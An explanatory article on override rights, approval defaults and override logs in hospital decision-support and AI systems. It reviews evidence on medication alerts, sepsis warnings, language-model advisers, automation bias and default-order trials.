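# Override rights, approval defaults and override logs in hospital AI systems

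## What counts as an override in a hospital system

Clinical decision support is software that gives hospital staff a recommendation, warning, score or prefilled order about a patient's care. Hospitals use related software to draft staff rosters and operating lists. An override is a decision that goes against the software's recommendation, including carrying out a changed version of it. Whoever installs such a system must decide what happens if nobody responds, how hard it is to override a recommendation, what a person must write down when overriding one, and what the hospital stores afterwards. These choices affect patient safety and whether anyone can find out later that the software was wrong.

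*AI enters the exam room*, in Scientific American, describes a case that shows how hard it can be to define an override. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. Following protocol, the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, so a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

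The software produced a flag, a protocol called for fluids in response, and the charge nurse gave the instruction to follow it. Hart and the physician overrode the recommendation to give fluids, but perhaps not the warning. The article does not report whether the woman had sepsis. If she did, the flag was right, although the fluids were wrong for her. A hospital that wants to count overrides therefore has to decide whether it is counting rejected warnings or rejected treatment recommendations. The catheter may also have been private information, meaning a relevant fact that the person knows and the algorithm does not have.

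### The kinds of system

The most familiar overrides involve medication alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's allergies, other drugs and dose limits, and shows a warning if the order breaks a rule. Most of these systems are rule-based. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, published in 2022, counted 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders over about eleven months, or roughly one for every ten orders.

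Deterioration and sepsis scores estimate how likely a patient is to get worse. Some add up points for abnormal vital signs, and others are statistical models fitted to past records. A score becomes a recommendation only when the hospital picks a threshold and ties a response to it. Triage tools rank waiting patients by urgency, so moving one patient up moves another down.

Bedside monitor alarms resemble decision-support alerts but are better counted separately. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, define a decision-support alert as a software message that comes from a rule, an order, a documentation event or a predictive model. A monitor alarm comes from a device, and its cause may be the patient's state or a loose sensor. A nurse who silences a loose-sensor alarm has not overridden any advice. Some products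 are harder to classify. In 2023 UC Davis Health began a trial of a chest sensor, and a nurse there told Scientific American that its notifications flagged changes in vital signs without specifics. It is unclear what would count as overriding such a notification, since it recommends nothing beyond checking the patient.

Overrides are harder to identify when the adviser is a language model. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR, for example, lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record in conversation. A tool like this answers in prose, which may contain several proposals or none. If the screen has no button for accepting or declining a proposal, the only trace of an override is what the clinician orders next.

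For rosters, patient assignments (which nurse looks after which patients) and operating lists, the system recommends a whole draft made of linked decisions. If a ward manager swaps the nurses on two shifts in a draft roster of 400, the override rate can correctly be reported as 0.5% of shifts or 100% of rosters.

### One recommendation, from data to revision

Suppose Hart's hospital had connected its sepsis flag to a draft order for fluids.

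The process starts with the data staff have entered so far, such as blood pressure, temperature and laboratory results. An event then triggers the calculation. Under CDS Hooks, a technical standard from the health-data standards body HL7, the record system calls a decision-support service at specific points in the clinician's work, such as when the clinician opens a chart or signs an order. The service sends back "cards" that contain information or suggestions.

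The system next displays the draft order, and its design determines what happens if nobody acts. Under an opt-in design, the order waits until a clinician approves it, while under an opt-out design it goes ahead unless someone declines it. An active-choice design has no default, so the user must pick an option before continuing.

The clinician then responds to the recommendation. With a soft stop, the clinician can get past it at the screen, while a hard stop requires outside help or can't be passed at all. The hospital may also require an override reason, either chosen from a menu ("patient on dialysis") or entered as free text.

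Whether something counts as an override depends on what someone decided for the patient. The on-screen response is only evidence of that decision, because the action that follows can differ from it. If the charge nurse had accepted the draft order on screen and Hart had then refused at the bedside, the response would have been an acceptance, but the patient would never have received the fluids. The reverse also happens, when a doctor dismisses a card and orders the same treatment by hand ten minutes later.

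The remaining design choice is what the hospital stores. A useful override log links the recommendation, the response and the final treatment. Developers can then revise the system, for example by changing its recommendations for patients on dialysis. They would struggle to think of that revision if the log recorded only that a card was dismissed, with nothing about the catheter or the dopamine.

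### Accepting, modifying, deferring, overriding, ignoring

The same draft order can meet several responses, and their effect depends partly on the default.

| Response | What the clinician does | Result under opt-in | Result under opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Approves the order as drafted | Fluids start | Fluids start |
| Modify | Orders a smaller volume or another treatment | The changed treatment starts | The changed treatment starts |
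| Defer | Postpones the decision, say until a doctor has examined the patient | Fluids wait | Fluids wait only if deferring pauses the order |
| Override outright | Declines the order | No fluids | No fluids |
| Ignore | Does nothing | No fluids | Fluids start |

Modifying a recommendation is an override, because the final decision differs from what was recommended. Deferring a decision counts as one only when the delay is so long that it amounts to a refusal. Ignoring a recommendation is not a decision, but it leads to opposite treatments under the two defaults.

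HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksFeedback definitions* allows two outcomes for a card, "accepted" and "overridden", and has no value for one that was modified or deferred. In *Using OverrideReason / Feedback outside suggestion*, a thread on an HL7 discussion forum, Vetter explains that a user can typically accept a suggestion or override a card only once, but can come back later to a card they ignored. Vetter adds that the record system may report an override without a reason, for example when the user viewed the card and dismissed it. The entry can therefore be identical whether a doctor closed the card to clear the screen or thought hard and disagreed.

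### Consent and exception

Engineers studying remotely operated underwater vehicles worked on the same problem decades before hospitals did. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) treated automation as a matter of degree. Their work led to a ten-level scale, which appears in the National Research Council's report on air traffic control, *Flight to the Future* (1997). At level 1 the human does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the human.

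The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for hospital defaults. Charles Billings, who worked on aircraft automation at NASA, drew on Sheridan's work and named the two sides management by consent and management by exception. Olson and Wuennenberg summarise the distinction in *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*, a paper from the early 2000s. Under management by consent the machine does not act until the operator approves, while under management by exception it acts unless the operator intervenes. In hospital terms these are opt-in and opt-out.

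An override may let a person stop an action before it happens, or only reverse it afterwards. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) compared three versions of a system that recognises and logs medication: one where the user confirms each result before the system records it, one that records automatically with an undo, and one that is fully automatic. The researchers kept the interface and recognition process the same and compared trust, perceived control, transparency and usability, but did not measure harm to patients. Undo works well enough for a log entry, but clinicians cannot reverse giving a patient a litre of fluid in the same way.

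Consent may be the safer arrangement, but only if the operator can properly judge the proposed action, which Olson and Wuennenberg point out requires enough information and time. Under exception, the operator does not have to approve the action but must notice what the system is doing, understand why, and have a way to stop it, which may be more demanding.

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested management by consent by asking 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descent scenarios while responding to clearances from air traffic control. In each descent, either the clearance had incompatible goals or the automation was about to carry it out wrongly. The pilots often missed these conflicts and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst on faulty implementation, above all when the automation did more than they expected. Olson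 and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the system and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. A doctor approving a bundle of draft orders is in a somewhat similar position, although ordinary ward work does not contain a planted conflict every time.

A machine's freedom to act without being asked is also separate from its power to resist correction. The National Research Council calls the first autonomy and the second authority. A hard stop on a dangerous dose has a lot of authority but very little autonomy, because it can only block. An automatic order that any nurse can cancel has a lot of autonomy but very little authority. High autonomy is dangerous when combined with authority that people cannot overcome in time. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) gives the Boeing 737 Max as its example. The automation kept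 pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to regain control, and 346 people died in two crashes.

The same paper argues that human oversight requires both a working override and help for people to break away from the machine's influence when the machine is wrong. This influence is usually called automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output with too little checking. In 1993 experiments reviewed by the National Research Council, people whose only task was to monitor an automated system were very good at catching its failures, but they became worse at it when they also had other manual tasks. They monitored better when the automation's reliability varied, presumably because they trusted it less. These findings suggest that automation bias could be worse on a busy ward with a mostly reliable system. Still, following a wrong recommendation does not prove automation bias. Hart's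 charge nurse may have deferred to the alert or to the protocol behind it, and the story does not make clear which.

### Four outcomes, and why the override rate is not enough

A recommendation can be right or wrong for the patient, and staff can follow it or override it. Of the four possible outcomes, overriding a right recommendation and following a wrong one are the two errors.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 recommendations are right. Team A overrides 45 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones, while Team B overrides 27 of the right ones and 70 of the wrong ones.

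| | Team A | Team B | No overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and followed | 855 | 873 | 900 |
| Right but overridden (error) | 45 | 27 | 0 |
| Wrong and overridden | 40 | 70 | 0 |
| Wrong but followed (error) | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| Override rate | 8.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Errors left | 105 | 57 | 100 |

Team B overrides the software more often than Team A and leaves a little over half as many errors. Team A does slightly worse than a team that always follows the software.

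Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and staff override *r* right recommendations and *w* wrong ones. The override rate is (*r* + *w*) / 1,000, and the number of errors left is 100 + *r* − *w*. You can infer very little about safety from the override rate, because the rate depends on the sum of *r* and *w*, while safety depends on their difference. At an override rate of 8.5%, the errors left could range from 15, if all 85 overrides hit wrong recommendations, to 185, if none do.

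The example assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that any treatment staff substitute for a wrong recommendation is right. These simplifications can change the result. If a needless override does less than about 89% of the harm of following a wrong recommendation, Team A does better than a team that never overrides. If staff often replace a wrong recommendation with another wrong treatment, Team B loses part of its advantage, but it still does better than a team that never overrides as long as more than about 39% of its replacements are right.

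The share of recommendations that are right also matters, and it isn't safe to assume 90% for every system. In the 2022 study of medication alerts, reviewers judged both the alerts and the physicians' responses in 382 cases, all involving drugs whose alerts physicians frequently overrode. Only 28 of those alerts were clinically relevant. When so few alerts are relevant, a team that overrides nearly all alerts could be doing its job well.

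## How well staff tell good recommendations from bad ones

A right to override helps patients only if staff override wrong recommendations and accept correct ones. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from medication alerts, and most of that comes from chart review. Reviewers take a sample of overrides, read each patient's record and use written criteria to decide whether the override was "appropriate", meaning right for the patient.

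### Medication alerts

An outpatient review published in 2014 covered 2,004,069 medication orders and the 157,483 alerts that rule-based software raised on them. Prescribers overrode 82,889 of the alerts (52.6%). The reviewers checked 600 of these overrides and judged about 53% appropriate. A 2018 review covered three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Prescribers there overrode 73.3% of allergy, drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and the reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides they assessed to be appropriate.

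The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate varied widely by type of alert. Outpatient prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts (which suggest a change for patients whose kidneys work poorly) at nearly the same rate, 77.4% and 78.0%, but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. In the hospital, the share judged appropriate was 96.5% for allergy alerts, 2.2% for kidney alerts, 98% for duplicate-drug alerts and 26.4% for age-based suggestions.

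Allergy alerts are often wrong because patients' allergy lists are inaccurate. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) examined intensive-care overrides in which the prescriber had called the warning inaccurate. Reviewers agreed with the prescriber's decision in 40 of 48 allergy cases, 30 of them because the patient had already tolerated the drug. In another case, someone had recorded a seafood allergy as an iodine allergy, which set off an alert for the heart drug amiodarone.

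The results also depend heavily on the criteria. In the same study, an override of a drug-interaction alert counted as inappropriate if the patient was at risk of harm from the interaction, however rare that harm was. By that rule, all 15 interaction overrides were inappropriate. Most involved drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and prescribers may have been relying on the close monitoring in intensive care. Reviewers who accepted monitoring as a good reason would presumably have judged some of these overrides appropriate. The two reviewers' 94% agreement shows only that they applied the criteria consistently.

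*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, found rates of appropriate overrides from 29.4% to 100%. The rate also depends on which overrides are sampled. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary-care alerts from 2009 to 2011, took eight overrides of drug-interaction alerts from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. Even in this group, 68.2% of the 496 overrides were appropriate. The inappropriate ones exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction.

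Fewer studies have tracked whether patients were harmed. In one, reviewers rated overrides made in six intensive-care units in 2016 and 2017 and judged 81.6% appropriate. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the 2,448 overrides. Other reviewers, who did not know these ratings, then looked for drug injuries and found 56. The rate was 16.5 injuries per 100 after inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 after appropriate ones.

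This sixfold difference doesn't mean that following the alerts would have prevented five in six of the injuries. Only four of the 56 injuries were definite, and an abnormal interval on a heart tracing counted as an injury. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness, but patients for whom an alert is right are likely to be at higher risk from the drug in ways that such adjustment can miss.

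### Why appropriate overrides don't prove good judgement

A prescriber could have a high rate of appropriate overrides without reading a single alert. Suppose a share *p* of alerts are wrong for the patient, and prescribers override wrong alerts at rate *h* and right ones at rate *f*. The share of overrides that are appropriate is then

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If prescribers can't tell right alerts from wrong ones, *h* equals *f* and the formula reduces to *p*. For example, if 90% of alerts are wrong, a prescriber who overrides every alert will override appropriately 90% of the time.

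*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, a 2022 study of rule-based medication alerts in a Seoul emergency department, reports that physicians responded appropriately in 353 of 382 cases (92.4%). But overriding every alert would have been right in at least 354 cases, because the alerts in those cases were irrelevant. Reviewers counted only 13 of the alerts as successes. The physicians' high score is therefore weak evidence that they noticed the few alerts that mattered.

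The same study suggests that raw logs can undercount overrides. The researchers sampled 200 alerts that the log counted as overridden and 182 that it did not. When they also counted cases in which the physician dropped the order but placed it again within 48 hours, the number of overrides rose from 200 to 355.

The other reviews described above can't separate *h* from *f* because their reviewers assessed only overrides and did not check how many accepted alerts were wrong.

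### Experiments with wrong AI advice

Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group saw unaltered recommendations, and the other saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

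The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. For the top diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points. These figures are averages over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three, reasoning scores there fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, so some of the physicians may never have seen the bad advice.

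However, the trial had no group without AI, so its result combines two effects. Physicians given a wrong answer lost the help that a right answer would have provided, and some were also misled. Only the second effect is automation bias. An experiment that records each physician's answer before showing the advice can separate the two.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how well 46 dermatology physicians told good recommendations from bad ones across 736 decisions. Each physician answered a question alone, saw a language-model system's answer with citations, and could then revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians switched to the right answer in 64.3% of cases where they had been wrong and the system was right, and kept their answer in 64.6% of cases where they had been right and the system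 was wrong. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right, but they still gave up about a third of the correct answers that it contradicted.

Physicians were much more likely to keep their correct answer when they thought none of the citations supported the system's wrong answer (23 of 25 cases) than when they thought at least one did (8 of 23). The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so someone already inclined to switch may have read the source more generously. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign convincing and unconvincing citations, which would have tested whether the citations themselves changed physicians' answers.

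Explanations may not help staff much in spotting bad recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also summarises three randomised trials in which physicians used language models for diagnosis or patient management. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of the three. If physicians were good at finding the model's mistakes and keeping its correct answers, they should have done better than the model alone.

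Case-specific help looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial published in 2026, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a coloured light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not test the two cues separately, so the general accuracy figure may have contributed little. The ratings would be less useful for catching errors that all three models make.

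### What staff do with AI alerts in practice

Experiments show how clinicians respond to errors planted in the recommendations. Hospital logs cover real patients, but it is harder to tell from them whether the clinician or the system was right.

TREWS, a machine-learning system that warns of sepsis, ran at five US hospitals and asked clinicians to evaluate each alert. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, found that clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. After adjustment, patients with sepsis whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours got their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner than other patients with sepsis.

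A companion paper by Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, compared deaths in 6,877 patients with sepsis. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Confirmations were not randomised, and a patient whose sepsis is easy to recognise may get both a quick confirmation and better treatment, so the difference can't be taken as a measure of the harm from dismissing a correct alert. The comparison also included only patients with sepsis, so it can't show what happened when clinicians confirmed a false alarm.

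The best record of how clinicians respond to a language model comes from Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red result. Clinicians must acknowledge a red result before continuing, but they don't have to change their decision. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how a clinical officer, Njeri, followed the tool's advice and referred a child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. Njeri said the child would otherwise have gone home.

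*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians rated a random sample of the records without knowing which group each came from. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which makes the tool's underlying model, GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

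At first, clinicians at Penda largely ignored the red alerts. Penda tracked how many visits were "left in red", meaning that the last check in some part of the visit still came back red. For a comparison group, the tool logged alerts without showing them to clinicians. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer visits in red than those who didn't. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally good. Its managers then coached staff and showed each clinician how their rate of visits left in red ranked against their colleagues', and the rate fell substantially.

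Korom and colleagues point out that when a case is left in red, the clinician may not have seen the alert, may not have read it, or may have decided against it. The left-in-red rate also counts every red alert as correct, so it rises when a clinician correctly rejects a bad alert and falls when the clinician obeys one. Pressure to lower the rate is therefore safe only while almost all the alerts are good.

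A later randomised trial in the same network had experts check both the alerts and the responses. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. A panel reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts.

| | Share of the 1,000 red alerts |
|---|---|
| **Panel's view of the advice** | |
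| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Neutral | 4.0% |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| **Clinician's response** | |
| Followed fully | 19.5% |
| Followed partly | 57.3% |
| Not followed | 23.2% |
| **Panel's view of the response** | |
| Justified | 28.4% |
| Not justified | 71.6% |

Clinicians overrode four in five red alerts, if following part of the advice counts as a modification and therefore as an override. The panel thought most of their decisions, 716 in all, were unjustified. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed some or all of it. Many probably fixed one of the problems the alert raised and left another.

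These are poor results for telling good advice from bad, but they mostly concern good advice that clinicians did not fully follow. Only 42 of the 1,000 outputs were unsafe or inappropriate, which is a small sample for judging how well clinicians spot bad advice. The panel reviewed only red alerts here, so this part of the trial can't show how often the tool gave a green result to a visit that needed a red one, or whether the clinician caught the mistake.

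Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. However, the panel rated diagnoses and treatment plans better in the AI group. Unlike Penda's managers in the earlier study, Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, and they suggest that uneven use may have reduced its effect. The trial compared access to the tool with no access, so it doesn't show what would have happened if clinicians had followed more of the advice.

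### A case where staff caught the errors

The most encouraging evidence comes from outside health care. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate, with the help of a risk score from a statistical model. For a time, a technical fault gave the model some wrong inputs, so workers saw wrong scores for some children. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

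The workers were doing their real jobs and did not know that anyone would later examine how they handled the errors. They could hear what the caller alleged and look up the family's records, so they had a good chance of noticing a score that didn't fit. In this study, however, a wrong score is one that differs from what the same model would have produced with correct inputs. The comparison doesn't show whether workers also caught cases in which the model had the right data and still misjudged the child's risk. Staff may notice a data fault more easily than a plausible but mistaken diagnosis.

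### What helps people discriminate

Much of the gap between the hotline and the diagnostic experiments is probably due to private information, since clinicians at the bedside often know things the algorithm doesn't. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 interview-based and other qualitative studies of machine-learning tools. In several of them, clinicians said the tools lacked bedside observations, conversations with the patient or free-text notes. One said that at the bedside they would pick up "one or two pieces of reliable, better-quality data" than the algorithm had. These interviews show that clinicians believe they know more, but not that this makes their overrides better. Experiments with written cases remove this advantage because everything the physician knows about the patient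 is on the page. They may underestimate how well the same physician would do with a patient in the room.

The experiments may have given staff more time than they have in practice. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per written case, while the median consultation in the Penda trial took 11 minutes, including seeing the patient. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to check independently. A clinician can check an allergy alert in seconds if the patient can say they took the drug last month, but may need another test to check a suggested diagnosis.

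The timing of the advice also matters. Penda first considered running its checks when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. In testing, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it awkward to change it. Penda moved the checks to the moment the clinician finishes a section of the notes, and coached staff who wrote their notes late to write them during the visit.

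Wrong AI recommendations mislead experienced staff less than inexperienced staff, but still mislead them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, so the drop may differ for a system whose record staff already know. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. A Nature Medicine study of nearly 800 people, described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed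 Patient*, likewise found that fluent AI explanations had much less influence on people with more clinical training, but still had some.

How often the system is wrong affects both how much harm it does and how likely staff are to notice its errors. Half the cases in the Pakistani trial contained errors, compared with 4.2% of the red alerts at Penda. If a wrong recommendation lowers accuracy by 28 points, an error rate of 4.2% would lower average accuracy by only about one point. This is a rough calculation across two very different settings, and rarer errors may each do more harm if staff stop looking for them. Drug alerts carry the opposite risk, because staff learn that most of them are useless and miss the few that aren't.

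Staff also get little feedback that would correct the habit. In the intensive-care study, reviewers found no drug injury after more than 83% of the inappropriate overrides in which the patient received the drug. A prescriber who wrongly dismisses a warning will therefore usually see no harm. Penda's coaching did give clinicians regular feedback, and over the study the share of visits that drew an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group. The clinicians seem to have learned to avoid what the tool would flag. Their individual scores showed how often they left an alert unresolved, but not whether they had been right to do so.

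## What happens when nobody acts: choosing the default

At Penda, the tool only gave advice, so when a clinician didn't read a red alert, the clinician's plan went ahead unchanged. If the tool had been able to change the prescription unless someone objected, every unread alert would have changed a treatment. The default therefore matters most for recommendations that staff are too busy to read.

### Six designs for one recommendation

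Suppose software recommends a palliative care consultation for a patient with advanced lung disease. Palliative care aims to relieve the symptoms and stress of serious illness, and patients can have it alongside treatment meant to cure them. The hospital could present the recommendation in six ways.

| Design | What the software does | If the clinician never responds | If the clinician clicks through without reading |
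|---|---|---|---|
| Show only | Displays the advice; the clinician must write any order | No consultation | No consultation |
| Opt-in approval | Drafts the order and holds it for approval | No consultation | Consultation, if the click was on "approve" |
| Active choice | Won't let the clinician finish the admission form without choosing yes or no | The form stays unfinished | Whichever option they hit |
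| Prefilled order | Ticks the consultation in a form the clinician has to sign anyway | No consultation, because nobody signed the form | Consultation |
| Opt-out | Places the order, which the clinician can cancel | Consultation | Consultation |
| Automatic action after a waiting period | Announces the order and places it after, say, 48 hours unless the clinician objects | Consultation, after the wait | Consultation, after the wait |

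The prefilled order is the hardest to classify. It needs a signature, so formally the clinician has consented to everything in the form. But a doctor admitting a patient at 2 a.m. has to sign the form to get the patient a bed, and signing it also orders the prefilled consultation. In practice, it works like an opt-out order for anyone who opens the form.

A default can also stop a treatment when nobody acts. Many hospitals, for example, set antibiotic orders to end after a fixed time unless a doctor renews them.

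### Why people leave defaults alone

Raban, Gates and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, give two reasons why defaults work. Rejecting a default takes effort, which they call an "effort tax", and people tend to believe that whoever set it had a good reason. Defaults also work because clinicians can't reject a setting they haven't noticed.

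Even a small difference in effort can affect what prescribers order. Two New York organisations set new opioid prescriptions to a default of 12 tablets, which took 9 keystrokes to order, compared with 24 for a larger quantity. At an academic practice where about 12% of prescriptions had been that small, the share rose immediately by 11 percentage points. At a group of community clinics where the share was already about 44%, there was no clear change. Prescribers there were mostly moving towards small quantities anyway, so the default may have saved them typing without much effect on what they ordered.

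It is hard to tell from order records whether a default works through effort, endorsement or inattention, but one hospital in Raban and colleagues' review came close to testing this. It preselected a platelet count in the form that doctors use to order platelet transfusions, and the share of transfusions with a count ordered rose from 7% to 59.4%. When the hospital reversed the change, the share fell to 7.5%. If the default had persuaded doctors that the count was useful, some would presumably have kept ordering it. Effort or inattention seems more likely, though doctors may have taken the reversal as a sign that the hospital no longer recommended the count.

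The reason a doctor accepts a default matters for safety. The doctor may trust the designer, which is at least a judgement about the designer, or may not have seen the ticked box and so made no judgement. The hospital's records show the same signed order in both cases.

### Trials of defaults

None of the default trials below tested a language model. The software followed fixed rules or simply filled in part of a form.

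Bongiovanni, Pletcher and colleagues (2023), in *Electronic health record intervention to increase use of NSAIDs as analgesia*, tested a prefilled order at three hospital sites in San Francisco. They hoped to reduce opioid use by getting doctors to use more NSAIDs (painkillers such as ibuprofen). They randomised clinicians to two versions of the admission form. One had an NSAID already ticked, and the other required an active choice, in which the clinician had to pick an NSAID or state that the patient had a contraindication (a medical reason not to take one).

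In 9,595 hospital encounters over a year, clinicians ordered an NSAID 36% of the time with the active choice and 43% with the ticked box. The ticked box did not reduce opioid use, and pain scores were slightly higher in that group. An earlier trial by the same team compared the active choice with the ordinary form and found no effect; clinicians ordered NSAIDs in 22% of encounters in both groups.

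About a quarter of the patients had a contraindication on record, such as chronic kidney disease or a past gastrointestinal bleed. By the trial's counts, clinicians ordered an NSAID for 18% of these patients with the active choice and 25% with the ticked box, a difference of about 7 percentage points. For patients without a contraindication, the difference was about 6 points. The default therefore raised orders about as much for patients who probably shouldn't have had the drug as for everyone else, even though text directly below the box listed the contraindications.

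Kidney injuries and deaths did not clearly increase, and new gastrointestinal bleeds occurred in about 1% of encounters in both groups. The hospital still changed the form after the trial, so the box now starts unticked when the record shows a contraindication, and the clinician can tick it.

The largest trial of an opt-out order concerned palliative care. *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) used a stepped-wedge design, in which all hospitals start with usual care and switch to the new system at different times, in random order. Eleven US hospitals enrolled 34,239 patients aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. Among the 24,065 who stayed at least three days, 43.9% had a consultation when the system ordered one by default, compared with 16.6% under usual care. Consultations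 also took place about a day sooner with the default order.

Length of stay, the trial's main outcome, did not change. More patients left hospital with do-not-resuscitate orders or went to a hospice, which is an improvement if those decisions matched what the patients wanted. *A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care* (Raeke, 2024) reports that clinicians cancelled fewer than 10% of the default orders. Yet more than half of the patients never saw a specialist, perhaps because the palliative care teams were short of staff. The trial did not require the hospitals to hire anyone, even though automatic orders increase the number of patients waiting to be seen.

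*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of automatic action after a waiting period. Each week a rule-based algorithm scored patients at 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee, and research staff checked the records of those it flagged. At seven of the clinics, the patient's clinician then received a message explaining why the patient was due for a palliative care referral. If the clinician did not opt out within 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient and offered a visit.

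Clinicians opted out for 31 of the 296 patients in this group, and 166 of the other 265 accepted the offer. Overall, 43.9% of the group completed a visit, compared with 8.3% of the 266 patients at the clinics with usual care. Among patients who died, 6.5% of this group had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% of the usual-care group. Quality of life did not improve, but about half of the patients who answered the first survey did not complete the final one, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit.

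Although this design was called "automatic", a researcher reviewed the chart, a clinician could object, and the patient could say no. The system acted by phoning patients, and more than a third of those who got a call declined the visit.

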